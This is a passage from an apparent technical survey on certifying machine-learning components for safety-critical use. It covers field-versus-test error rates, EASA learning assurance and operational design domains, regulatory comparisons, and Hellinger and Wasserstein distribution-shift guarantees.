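In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) replace the search for the most probable cells with random sampling. They compress a collection of images, estimate the density around each one and pick some at random. For each chosen image, they estimate how often small random changes cause it to be misclassified. They then average these estimates, weighting each image by its estimated density.

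Weighting by density counts common kinds of image twice if the collection already reflects the field, because they are more numerous in it. The correct weight is the field density divided by the collection density, which is proportional to the field density only if the collection covers the possible inputs evenly. Dong and colleagues assume that their collection represents the field, and if it does, a plain average would be the better estimate. For MNIST, their weighted estimate is much lower than the plain one.

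Dong and colleagues' account of how a component fits into a system does not depend on this detail. They simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They began with a structured search for hazards, then traced how a misclassified object could send wrong data to the path planner and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. A fault tree links the probability of that outcome to the classifier's error rate, much as in Pai's example. They suggest basing the overall target on the safety record of human divers and remote operators, but warn that the historical data may not exist.

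Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately disturbed inputs, had lowered the estimated failure rate in their other experiments. On the robot it reduced the detector's average precision on undisturbed images from 0.98 to about 0.81, which a test of robustness alone would not have shown. They warn that a loss this large can make the component less reliable overall.

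### Certifying robustness for a modelled population of inputs

If engineers can write a program that generates realistic inputs, they can certify a network for the population the program produces. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, did this for a network that recognises handwritten characters. Their generator is a probabilistic program that builds each character through a series of random choices, with probabilities learned from examples.

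One method is to draw characters from the program and estimate the probability that a random small change to each one alters the network's answer. A character counts as robust if this probability is below a chosen threshold. With enough characters, the share that passes is close to the share in the whole population, with a stated confidence. A plain sampling method needs four times as many characters to halve the error.

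The probabilities can be too small to estimate with random trials. If one change in ten billion alters the answer, 100,000 trials will almost certainly find none. The researchers therefore use a method called multilevel splitting, which keeps the changes that come closest to altering the answer, makes variations of them, and repeats. Each round has a moderate probability, such as one in ten, and multiplying these gives the overall probability. Because this is slow, they ran it on 60 characters and used a regression to predict the results for 740 others.

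About 95% of characters passed at a threshold of one in 100,000, 86% at one in ten billion, and 74% at one in 10¹⁵. The whole calculation took less than two hours on a desktop computer.

This certificate takes the population into account, but buyers should know its limits. The test checked only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. The speed comes from the regression, so the result depends on how well the regression fits. The population consists of characters produced by the program, so if customers write with a thick marker and the program was trained only on writing from thin pens, the 95% does not apply to them.

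### Adversarial examples that users will meet

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the component makes an error on it. Testers usually try to find as many as possible. Zhao and colleagues argue in their paper on operational adversarial examples that testers should instead look for those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This condition is stricter than realism, because a realistic picture can still show something the component will almost never encounter.

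In the camera example, retraining that halves the errors at dusk would lower the summer error rate from 0.29% to 0.19%. Correcting a weakness that affects one image in a million would lower it by at most 0.0001 percentage points, even if that weakness looks more striking in a research paper.

Zhao and colleagues propose a loop in which testers estimate the profile, choose starting images that are both common and likely to cause errors, search for natural-looking failures around them, retrain the model and measure its reliability again. They present this as a plan and report no experiments. They leave out malicious attackers, whose choices are hard to describe with a distribution.

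### How low a failure rate testing can support

Even with a perfect profile of expected use, testing can support only moderate claims about reliability. If a component fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So n trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that p is at most 3/n.

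Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology include Musa's suggested targets for failures of different severity. The table adds how much testing the 3/n rule requires for each target.

| Consequence of a failure | Target, failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one copy running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of deaths | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
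| One or two deaths | 1 in a million | 3 million | 342 years |
| Loss of $1,000 | 1 in a thousand | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Loss of $10 | 1 in ten | 30 | 30 hours |

A thousand copies running in parallel could complete the test in the second row in about four months, but the test in the first row would take 342 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. They extended this conclusion to fault-tolerant designs, which run several separately written versions and rely on them to fail independently. Two versions that each fail once in 30,000 hours would fail together about once in a billion hours if they failed independently, but confirming that by testing would again take billions of hours.

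Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". For example, if all failure rates seem equally plausible before testing, a system that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure has only a one-half chance of getting through another 10,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock asked in 2016 how many miles of driving would demonstrate the reliability of an automated vehicle. For a target of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the 3/n rule requires 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Lin and colleagues also estimated that showing differences in safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. After each software change, the earlier miles may no longer count.

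One reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. They have seen the design, earlier versions and other tests, and Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the new trials. Conservative Bayesian inference does this without requiring a complete prior distribution. The assessor states one or two beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any testing, that a component fails at most once in 10,000 trials. The target is one failure in 1,000. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is exactly one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above the target. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the component meets the target is

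0.9·e^(−0.0001n) / (0.9·e^(−0.0001n) + 0.1·e^(−0.001n)).

This reaches 95% confidence after about 830 trials, compared with 3,000 under the simple rule. The same beliefs, scaled to one failure in a billion hours, would reduce the required testing from 3 billion hours to 830 million, which is still impractical. Most of the confidence comes from the 90%, so the assessor needs good grounds for that figure.

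Zhao and colleagues had earlier used a Bayesian method to improve on Kalra and Paddock's, but had not shown where the prior belief should come from. They offer their cell model as a source. Its estimates for images, 3.7% and 23.4%, are much too high to support a belief about one failure in a billion hours. For a learned component, a system design that tolerates a high error rate per image, as Pai's does, is more promising, though it must then handle errors that occur together.

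Guidelines for conventional aircraft software deliberately leave out failure probabilities, as Pai notes, and instead require a more rigorous development process for more critical functions. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) accepts that quantification won't be practical for all software and so is unlikely to become an explicit requirement. But where it is practical, Ashmore adds, developers who only follow the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. That seems right for learned components, because their errors are often frequent enough to measure.

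### Rare failures with severe consequences

Weighting by frequency can make a dangerous fault look negligible. If one image in 10,000 shows a vehicle on the runway and the camera system misses the vehicle every time, those misses add only 0.01 percentage points to its error rate of 0.29%.

The remedy is to set a separate target for each kind of harm. Aviation already does this by lowering the permitted frequency of a failure as its severity rises. Similarly, Dong and colleagues propose counting only the misclassifications that affect safety. Williams's (2014) tutorial on Musa's methods, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, teaches engineers to combine profiles with information on how critical each operation is.

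Testers also don't have to sample inputs at their natural frequency. If a component misses no vehicles in 300 runway images that contain them, the 3/n rule supports a miss rate of at most 1% for such images. Collecting those 300 at random from the field would take about 3 million images. Testers can stage the scenes or search for them with much less effort, measure the error rate on them separately, and then use the profile to calculate the total error rate.

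None of this helps with a hazard that nobody has thought of. Such a hazard has no target and no test images, and if it is rare, it will barely affect the average.

### When nobody knows the profile

A more basic objection is that developers rarely know the field distribution when they apply for approval, and use can change after release. Images are the hardest case because density estimates become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows. Zhao and colleagues list obtaining an accurate profile for high-dimensional inputs among the unsolved problems of their method. Compressing the images first helps only if the compression keeps whatever causes the errors.

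For many decisions, though, a rough profile is enough. If the operator of the camera system knows only that dusk images will make up between 5% and 40% of the total, the error rate lies between about 0.2% and 0.86%, which meets a target of 1%. For a target of 0.5%, the operator needs to know whether the share of dusk images will stay below 21%, which depends on timetables and seasons.

A certificate could therefore state an error rate for each condition and let each operator supply the frequencies. For a component with many buyers, this would be more suitable than a single figure for an average buyer, since that average may not match any real buyer's use. The method works only if the error rate within each condition is the same in the field as in the test. The 2% for dusk is an average over the dusk images in the test, and it will be too low if evenings in the field are often wet and those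 in the test were dry.

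## Approval for a declared set of operating conditions

Aviation authorities have long approved aircraft for stated speeds, altitudes and weather, and crews keep within those limits. Crews need to recognize the current conditions, but nobody has to forecast how often each condition will occur. For example, pilots can see whether it is dusk even if the airline does not know what share of next winter's landings will take place at dusk. Regulators are now applying the same method to learned components. The developer declares the conditions in which the component is meant to work and shows that the data cover them, and the operator uses the component only in those conditions.

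The declared conditions form the component's operational design domain, or ODD. Its main advantage is that an operator can check it one flight at a time. The operator can use a clock and a weather report to tell whether a landing is within the approved conditions, but would need records of many landings to detect that dusk landings had risen from one in ten to four in ten. The declaration also makes the developer responsible for performance inside the domain and the operator responsible for staying inside it.

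### EASA's learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described how a learned component could be approved for a declared set of operating conditions in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper is non-binding guidance for applicants. It covers components that assist people or work with them as a team, and the model must stay fixed after approval.

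EASA distinguishes the operational domain, which is the set of conditions for a whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component inside it. For a landing aid, the operational domain might list distances, heights and weather. The ODD might add the brightness and contrast of the camera image and the blur from vibration. The ODD can also be narrower than the operational domain. If the landing aid has to work in light fog but the ODD of the neural network that processes its camera images excludes fog, another sensor or the pilot must take over in fog.

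The permitted range of one parameter can depend on another. Aircraft usually descend towards a runway at about 3 degrees, so their normal height depends on their distance from it. Suppose a domain allowed every height up to 1,115 feet at every distance up to 3 nautical miles. Only about one seventh of those combinations would lie on a descent path between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees, and the developer would have to collect data for many approaches that no pilot would fly.

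Conventional software assurance traces code back to requirements, which does not work for millions of weights fitted to data. EASA addresses this with learning assurance, a set of planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements and copes with new and disturbed inputs.

Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and up again through tests. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), from a joint project of EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, describes how work on data and training turns the V into a W. Developers first derive the component's requirements from those of the system. They then collect and label data, choose the type of model and the performance measures,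 train the model and evaluate it on separate test data. Next, they convert the model to run on aircraft hardware and verify it again, because the conversion may change its behaviour. An independent check then confirms that they used the data correctly and that the data match the requirements.

The objectives that matter most for the gap between test and field are these:

| Objective in the concept paper | What the applicant provides | What it refers to |
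|---|---|---|
| DA-03 | The parameters of the ODD, with their ranges and dependencies | A set of conditions |
| DM-07, completeness | Evidence that the data cover the domain | A set of conditions |
| DM-07, representativeness | Evidence that the data are independent samples from the right distribution | A probability distribution |
| LM-04 and LM-14 | A numerical limit on the gap between development and operational performance, checked on test data | A probability distribution |
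| LM-12 | Tests of the model's stability under small disturbances, over the whole domain | A set of conditions |
| LM-13 | Tests in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the domain | A set of conditions, and some inputs beyond it |

The limits on use are therefore a set, while part of the evidence behind the approval depends on a distribution.

### Complete data and representative data

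A dataset is complete if it covers every part of the ODD, and representative if it contains the parts in the right proportions. To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the ODD into multidimensional boxes and counting the data points in each. LARD 2.0, the runway dataset, has about 110,000 images. Dividing three parameters into ten ranges each gives 1,000 boxes, with an average of 110 images per box. Dividing six parameters the same way gives a million boxes, at least 89% of which would be empty.

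EASA considers data representative when they are "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". Sampling uniformly can conflict with sampling according to the right distribution. For example, LARD 2.0 samples every runway equally, whereas the right distribution for an airline would contain more images of busy runways.

For simple parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness, applicants can use standard statistical tests to compare their data with an expected distribution. If they expect 10% of landings to take place at dusk and 10% of their images show dusk, the data pass, even if the expectation is wrong. EASA considers the lack of reliable information about these distributions a major difficulty and expects each case to require extensive expert judgement.

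Cima and colleagues write that inputs in operation must fit the right distribution, which developers identify from the requirements, and call this "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". By that account, the performance guarantee could fail to hold even when every input is within the declared ranges, if the inputs follow a different distribution.

### Limits on the gap and tests of robustness

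The gap in LM-04 is |E_out − E_in|, where E_in is the error in development and E_out is the expected error in operation. Statistical learning theory provides limits that hold with probability 1 − δ. EASA gives one based on the VC dimension d, which measures how many different patterns a family of models can fit:

gap < √[(d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N],

where N is the number of training examples. With d = 1,000, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 23 percentage points. With 10 million examples it is about 3 points. A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with the number of its weights, which is often in the millions, so for large networks the limit is usually too loose to help. EASA acknowledges this and points to limits that applicants can calculate from a large, separate test set.

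For N independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between the measured and true error rates to at most √(ln 40 / (2N)) with 95% confidence, regardless of the size of the network. This limit is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 images and 0.14 points for a million.

But both formulas assume that the inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the examples. Calling E_out the operational error makes the same assumption. In the camera example, an increase in dusk images from 10% to 40% raised the error rate by 0.57 percentage points, which is four times the limit for a million test images.

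The objectives on stability and robustness depend less on the mix. Under LM-12, applicants test the trained model with expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, in ordinary conditions and at the edges of the domain. LM-13 adds tests with adverse weather such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and adversarial inputs. EASA calls formal proofs promising for this objective but says they seem limited to local evaluations. A certified radius cannot replace the data requirements in this scheme.

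### What the MLEAP project found feasible

Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis spent two years testing methods for meeting these objectives. They worked on transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) reports the results. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the concept paper already incorporated early findings from this work.

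Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that influence the completeness and representativeness of data, and no tool they tested could isolate even a few of them. They conclude that all methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and require rigorous expert analysis. The methods gave some results for images and tables of numbers, but nothing helpful for speech.

Galibert and colleagues found that theoretical limits on the generalisation gap were precise enough for moderately sized networks to increase confidence that test performance would persist, but were inconclusive for deep networks. They therefore recommend adding statistical tests, simulation of different scenarios and conformal prediction, which gives a range or set of answers for each prediction with a stated error rate. They also note that when a model reaches 95% accuracy, developers need to know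 how the remaining errors are distributed. The distribution matters a great deal if, for example, most of those errors occur at dusk.

Engineers can verify mostly local robustness properties, except where the component has few inputs. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so the objectives look achievable for components like it. Applicants can assemble useful evidence for a network that processes camera images, but much of it still depends on an expert's opinion of whether the images are representative.

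### From guidance to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation. The notice proposes a general framework of detailed specifications to address the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes the scope as systems trained on data that assist people or work in a team with them, which is similar to the scope of the concept paper. The consultation was to last three months, and EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

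EASA (2026) still described the first notice as a proposal in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities. The paper's list of recent work includes neither the second notice nor a decision on the first. The paper defines AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift after release.

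In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, where a human may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Comments were due by 12 August.

Industry is still writing the standard that should fill in the details, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The target was previously June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a companion document on use cases due in mid-2027. EASA expects industry standards to provide the parameters of the ODD, and Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency does not specify the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. For now, each applicant has to propose its own parameters and persuade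 EASA that they are sufficient.

### When dusk flights quadruple

Suppose the camera system from the previous section has an ODD that includes daylight and dusk, and the system's error rate must not exceed 0.5%. When one image in ten is taken at dusk, the error rate is 0.29% and the system passes. The airline then changes its timetable, and four images in ten are taken at dusk. Every flight is still inside the ODD, but the error rate is now 0.86%.

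The component is operating where it is permitted to, so an operator who compares each flight with the declared ranges will find nothing wrong. Detecting a problem in this case depends on monitoring the errors or the mix of inputs, which EASA also expects applicants to provide for.

A regulator could prevent this without forecasting timetables by requiring the component to meet the target in every condition separately. If the error rate is at most 0.5% in both daylight and dusk, it is at most 0.5% for any mix of the two. The developer would have to reduce the 2% error rate at dusk or remove dusk from the ODD. EASA's guidance can be read this way, since it lets developers shrink the ODD to the area where performance meets the requirements.

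Testing every condition takes a lot of data, however. Showing an error rate of at most 0.5% requires 600 independent images without an error, by the 3/n rule. Testing 1,000 boxes would therefore take 600,000 images, over five times as many as LARD 2.0 contains for training and testing together. The mix of conditions within a box, such as wet and dry evenings, can also change. The regulator could instead approve the system on condition that dusk images stay below 21% of the total. This needs fewer test images, but it makes the approval one for a range of distributions.

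### Rules for cars, medical devices and high-risk AI

The car industry's standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a driving function works as designed but the design does not suit the situation. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and look for conditions that trigger failures, such as low sun. The standard also provides for validation targets, such as a number of test hours or kilometres, but meeting them provides little evidence about risk unless the test driving resembles normal use. It thus combines a set of conditions with their frequencies, much as EASA does. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to learned components in road vehicles and covers dataset management.

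UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, more clearly bases approval on a set of operating conditions. The manufacturer declares the conditions in which the system can drive without intervention, including speed, weather and time of day. The system must detect when it is about to leave those conditions and ask the driver to take over. A car that spends twice as many hours in the rain as expected is still within its approval if the declared conditions include rain.

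In medicine, the corresponding idea is the intended use population. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers test on data that represent this population. An intended use population is closer to a distribution than an ODD is, because it has proportions of old and young patients, or of mild and severe cases. But a hospital whose patients are older than average can still use the device within its approved indications.

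The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act takes a similar position for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 10 requires datasets that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, have appropriate statistical properties, and take account of the geographical and other features of the setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Neither article requires the provider to write down a distribution, so an auditor has no fixed reference for judging whether the data are representative. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

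The white paper *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (2025) describes an audit catalogue from the Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA that goes further. The catalogue combines a statistically defined application domain with risk-based minimum performance requirements and tests on independently sampled data. In the camera example, the applicant would have to say how to draw a random image from the intended use, perhaps by picking a random flight from the timetable and a random moment in its approach. The share of dusk images would then be part of the definition, and a new timetable would require a new test.

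Of these rules, this one gives test results the clearest meaning, but it is hard to apply to a new product because there may be no flights to sample yet. Two airlines with different timetables would also need different tests, so a developer who sells to fifty airlines has good reason to prefer an operational design domain (ODD).

### How well named parameters describe a domain

This approach depends on the parameters people choose to describe the operating conditions. The five inputs of ACAS Xu describe its conditions completely, but an image depends on far more factors than an engineer can list. EASA writes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images".

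LARD 2.0 shows that a component can fail badly inside a domain because of a factor that the named parameters leave out. Its five image sources have the same domain according to those parameters, since they share the permitted aircraft positions and the clear weather. Yet the detector trained only on X-Plane images did poorly on the other four sources, though the differences between simulators may be larger than those between real cameras.

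A description with few parameters leaves out important differences. Experts can review the list of parameters, as EASA recommends, and add those that turn out to matter, but each addition multiplies the number of boxes that the data have to cover, until complete testing becomes impossible.

An alternative is to derive the domain from data. EASA describes one such method from its first project with Daedalean, a "distribution discriminator" that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. This probability should be high for suitable datasets and low for others, which can be checked without labels. A discriminator can respond to image texture or other features that have no name. It can also learn that height and distance are correlated on an approach, so it can exclude the six sevenths of the simple box that no pilot would fly.

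A discriminator could also detect a changed mix of conditions, because it evaluates whole datasets. If 10% of images are expected to come from dusk, a random sample of 1,000 should contain about 100 dusk images, with a standard deviation of 9.5. If it contains 400, the mix has clearly changed, even though each image is acceptable on its own.

A domain derived from data has the faults of its data, though. If the developer collected only dry evenings, a good discriminator may reject wet ones, which is safe but restricts use, while a poor one accepts them. The developer can detect this error only with the unsuitable examples that somebody thought to include. A pilot also can't plan a flight around a boundary in a space of features that only a network can compute, as they can around a visibility limit. Named limits for planning and a data-derived check for what they miss would work better together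 than either would alone. Galibert and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that the ODD should guide data collection in advance and developers should then use the trained model to find where the dataset needs correction.

Developers who use test results to redraw the operational design domain need fresh test data afterwards. Suppose a component has a true error rate of 0.5% in every condition, and the developer tests each condition on 200 images. If the developer then removes every condition with two or more errors from the domain, the rest will average an error rate of about 0.25% on those same images. This apparent improvement comes entirely from discarding the unlucky results. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, and the same applies to changing the domain.

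## Guarantees over a set of possible field distributions

An approval that lets the camera system operate as long as dusk images stay below 21% of the total covers every mix of daylight and dusk under that limit, so it does not depend on a prediction of next winter's timetable. But it covers only one kind of difference between the field and the test, and someone had to identify that difference in advance. A guarantee over an uncertainty set is more general, because it limits the error for every field distribution Q within a stated distance of the test distribution P, whatever the kind of difference.

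This is useful to a developer who sells to fifty airlines. Nobody can forecast fifty field distributions, and any list of named conditions will leave out something that affects images. The developer can instead publish one curve for all fifty buyers that shows the highest possible error at each distance from P. The curve covers unnamed differences, such as the image textures that caused errors in the runway detector trained on a single simulator. It also shows how fast the guarantee weakens as conditions move away from P, which an ordinary test score does not. Whether anyone can know how far a real field distribution is from P is a separate problem.

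### A limit based on the test error

Weber, Li and colleagues trace the general approach back to work on inventory management in 1958. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, apply it to large neural networks. They measure the difference between P and Q by the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = √( ½ ∫ (√p(z) − √q(z))² dz ),

where z is an input together with its correct answer. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. Under label shift, the integral becomes a sum over the classes. If one class grows from 10% to 20% of the inputs and the others shrink in proportion, the distance is about 0.1.

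The certificate needs the mean and variance of the model's loss on P and the largest loss that is possible. It does not use the network's weights, so it works for a network of any size. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the mean is the error rate ε and the variance is ε(1 − ε). For every Q within a distance ρ of P, the field error is then at most

ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε).

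With a test error of 5% and a distance of 0.1, the three terms are 5, 6.1 and 1.8 percentage points, so the field error is at most about 12.9%. At a distance of 0.2 the limit is about 23.8%.

The proof treats the square root of each distribution as a vector of length 1. The distance between P and Q determines the angle between their vectors, and the error rate also corresponds to an angle. In the worst case, the two angles add up. For example, a 5% error rate corresponds to 13 degrees and a distance of 0.1 to 8 degrees, so the worst-case error rate is the squared sine of 21 degrees, or about 12.9%.

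| Test error | Limit at distance 0.05 | Limit at distance 0.1 | Limit at distance 0.2 | Limit at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 12.1% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 8.5% | 12.9% | 23.8% | 36.9% |
| 16% | 21.5% | 27.6% | 41.0% | 55.4% |

Nobody can lower these limits without further information, because each is reached by some Q. For a test error of 5% and a distance of 0.1, that Q makes every input the model gets wrong 2.6 times as common and every other input 8% rarer.

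Most real changes do not match a model's mistakes so closely. Suppose all of the model's 5% error comes from the class that grows from 10% to 20%, so the model gets half of that class wrong. The field error is then 10%, which is below the limit of 12.9%. If the model has the same error rate in every class, the field error stays at 5%.

Some changes do cause as much error as the certificate allows, though. Weber and colleagues tested their certificate on a classifier trained to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, using images in which the low digits were green and the high ones red. The classifier learned to rely on colour, so it was perfect on these images and failed when the colours were swapped. If 10% of the field images have swapped colours, the Hellinger distance is 0.23 and the certificate allows an error of 10%, which is exactly the error of a classifier that gets every swapped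 image wrong.

Weber and colleagues also computed certificates for a large image classifier, EfficientNet-B7, on ImageNet, and for language models that classify reviews and pairs of sentences. They describe the ImageNet result as the first informative one at that scale, meaning that the limit is below the largest possible error. The largest dataset in their survey of earlier methods is MNIST. Their published curves allow for sampling error and hold with 99% confidence, whereas the table above is calculated as if the test error were exact.

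The limits were compared with actual errors on 100,000 altered class mixes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews, made by thinning out classes, removing them or adding new ones. The measured errors stayed clearly below the certified limits. The gap arises partly because random changes are unlikely to include the worst one, and partly because a certificate for a given distance covers every shift of that size, including changes in the correct answers, whereas these tests changed only the class frequencies.

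### Using what is known about the conditions

This generality makes the bound much looser for the camera system. An increase in the share of dusk images from 10% to 40% corresponds to a Hellinger distance of 0.26. With a test error of 0.29%, the certificate guarantees only that the field error is at most 16.4%, while the true error is 0.86%. The certificate can guarantee a target error of 0.5% only up to a distance of 0.012, which corresponds to a dusk share of about 11%. The separate error rates for daylight and dusk had justified a share of up to 21%.

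Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, recover much of this loss by dividing P into groups. They wanted to bound a model's error on populations in which each outcome is equally common among, for example, men and women. Dividing P splits its distance from Q into one part for changes in group sizes and another for changes within each group. If only the sizes change, the problem reduces to finding the worst permitted mix of known error rates, and the bound is tight.

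The same method works for the camera. If the distributions of images within daylight and within dusk stay the same, a dusk share of up to 40% means an error of at most 0.86%. If the images within each condition may also shift by a distance of up to 0.1, because some evenings are wetter than those in the test, the limit rises to 7.8% for dusk and 3.0% for daylight, or 4.9% overall. That is much better than 16.4%, but well above 0.86%, because the earlier guarantee assumed that nothing changed within a condition.

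A developer could combine this with an operational design domain by using the declared conditions as the groups and allowing some unexplained change within each. The developer would then not need an exact forecast of the mix of conditions. This combination would not meet strict targets, since even a component with no test errors may have a field error of 2% at a distance of 0.1.

### Moving inputs instead of changing their frequency

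If an airline fits a new camera that gives every image a slight blue tint, none of the new images could have come from the old camera. The Hellinger distance is then 1, so the certificate allows an error of 100%, although the change may be harmless. The Wasserstein distance is more suitable here. It is the smallest average distance the inputs of P must move to turn P into Q. If every image moves a distance of 0.2, the Wasserstein distance is at most 0.2, whether or not the two sets of images overlap.

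Certified radii for single inputs already imply a guarantee over a set of field distributions. If inputs move by ε on average, at most a share ε/r of them can move by r or more. Any other input with a certified radius of r keeps its prediction. The ImageNet classifier with a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 therefore has an accuracy of at least 39% on any field distribution that an average movement of 0.05 can produce, provided that moving an image does not change its correct label.

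Certificates designed for Wasserstein distances go back, for neural networks, to Sinha and colleagues in 2018. Their method sets a price λ for moving an input, where the cost c usually grows with the square of the distance. For each test input z, a program looks for the altered input z′ with the highest loss after subtracting the price. If the total cost of the shift is at most ρ, the field loss is at most

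λρ + average over z of max over z′ of [loss(z′) − λ·c(z, z′)].

When the penalty for shifting the data is high enough relative to the curvature of the loss, each search has a single peak, so the program can find the true maximum. This requires a smooth network and a limit on how fast its gradient can change. Weber and colleagues found that such limits are practical to compute only for small networks. In their comparison on synthetic data, Sinha and colleagues' certified bound on the loss quickly reached the largest possible value as the shift grew, and it was looser for larger networks.

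*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the need for a smooth network by adding randomness to the input. The system applies a random transformation, such as a change in colour balance, to each image before classifying it. If two images are close together, their randomised versions are hard to tell apart, so the classifier must have nearly the same accuracy on both. The two accuracies differ by at most the total variation distance between the randomised versions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. The paper bounds this distance by a concave function ψ of the distance between the images. Averaging over all images then gives the theorem that accuracy on Q is lower than accuracy on P by at most ψ(ε), where ε is the Wasserstein distance between P and Q.

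For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf(ε / (2√2·σ)), where erf is the error function. Accuracy falls by at most 4 percentage points if ε is a tenth of σ, 20 points if it is half of σ, and 38 points if the two are equal. Unlike smoothing single inputs, this method needs only one noisy copy per image. Certifying the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence.

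Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with changes in colour balance, hue, and brightness and saturation. They change colour balance by multiplying the red, green and blue values by powers of two, and measure the distance in the exponents. Raising every red value by 25% and lowering every green value by 20% gives a distance of 0.46. With σ = 1, accuracy falls by at most 18 percentage points if this change affects every image, and by at most 9 if it affects half of them.

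A different way of randomising the colours, which picks one colour channel at random and uses only that, gave a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour changes of any size. A change in colour balance makes a whole channel brighter or darker but doesn't alter the pattern within it, so the classifier receives the same picture once the brightness is normalised. The certificate for hue also doesn't depend on the size of the shift, because the randomisation makes all rotations of the colour wheel equivalent. Guarantees this strong are available only where the classifier can do without the information that changes, so a network that has to tell a red light from a green one can't get them for hue.

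For brightness and saturation, the system draws random shifts from a range of width a, and an average shift of ε in the field lowers accuracy by at most ε/a. With a range of 1, an average shift of 0.1 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Across the three transformations, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an ordinary network on randomly changed images.

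The guarantee also covers attackers with a limited average budget. An attacker with an average budget of 0.5 per image can leave half of the images unchanged and move the others by 1. A certified radius of 0.5 for each image would not cover the moves of 1.

The guarantee is simpler if field conditions can shift each input by at most a fixed amount. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) considers this case for prediction ranges. Suppose 95% of a system's distance estimates are within 40 metres of the truth in the test, and a change in conditions can add at most 10 metres to any error. A range of 50 metres either side of the estimate then covers at least 95% of errors in the field. Chu (2026) shows in *Concave Certificates* that the worst case under such a limit is essentially the average of the worst cases around the individual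 inputs, so the problem reduces to finding guarantees for each input.

Testers can also search for a damaging field distribution Q. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) describes a program that does this within a chosen Wasserstein distance. The program might raise the debt-to-income ratios of a credit model's applicants or the ages of a diagnostic model's patients. Such a search can't show that no worse distribution exists. If a certificate bounds the error at 20% and the search finds a distribution with an error of 18%, the bound is close to the true worst case. If the search finds only 6%, either the certificate is loose or the search missed a worse distribution.

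### Which distance to use

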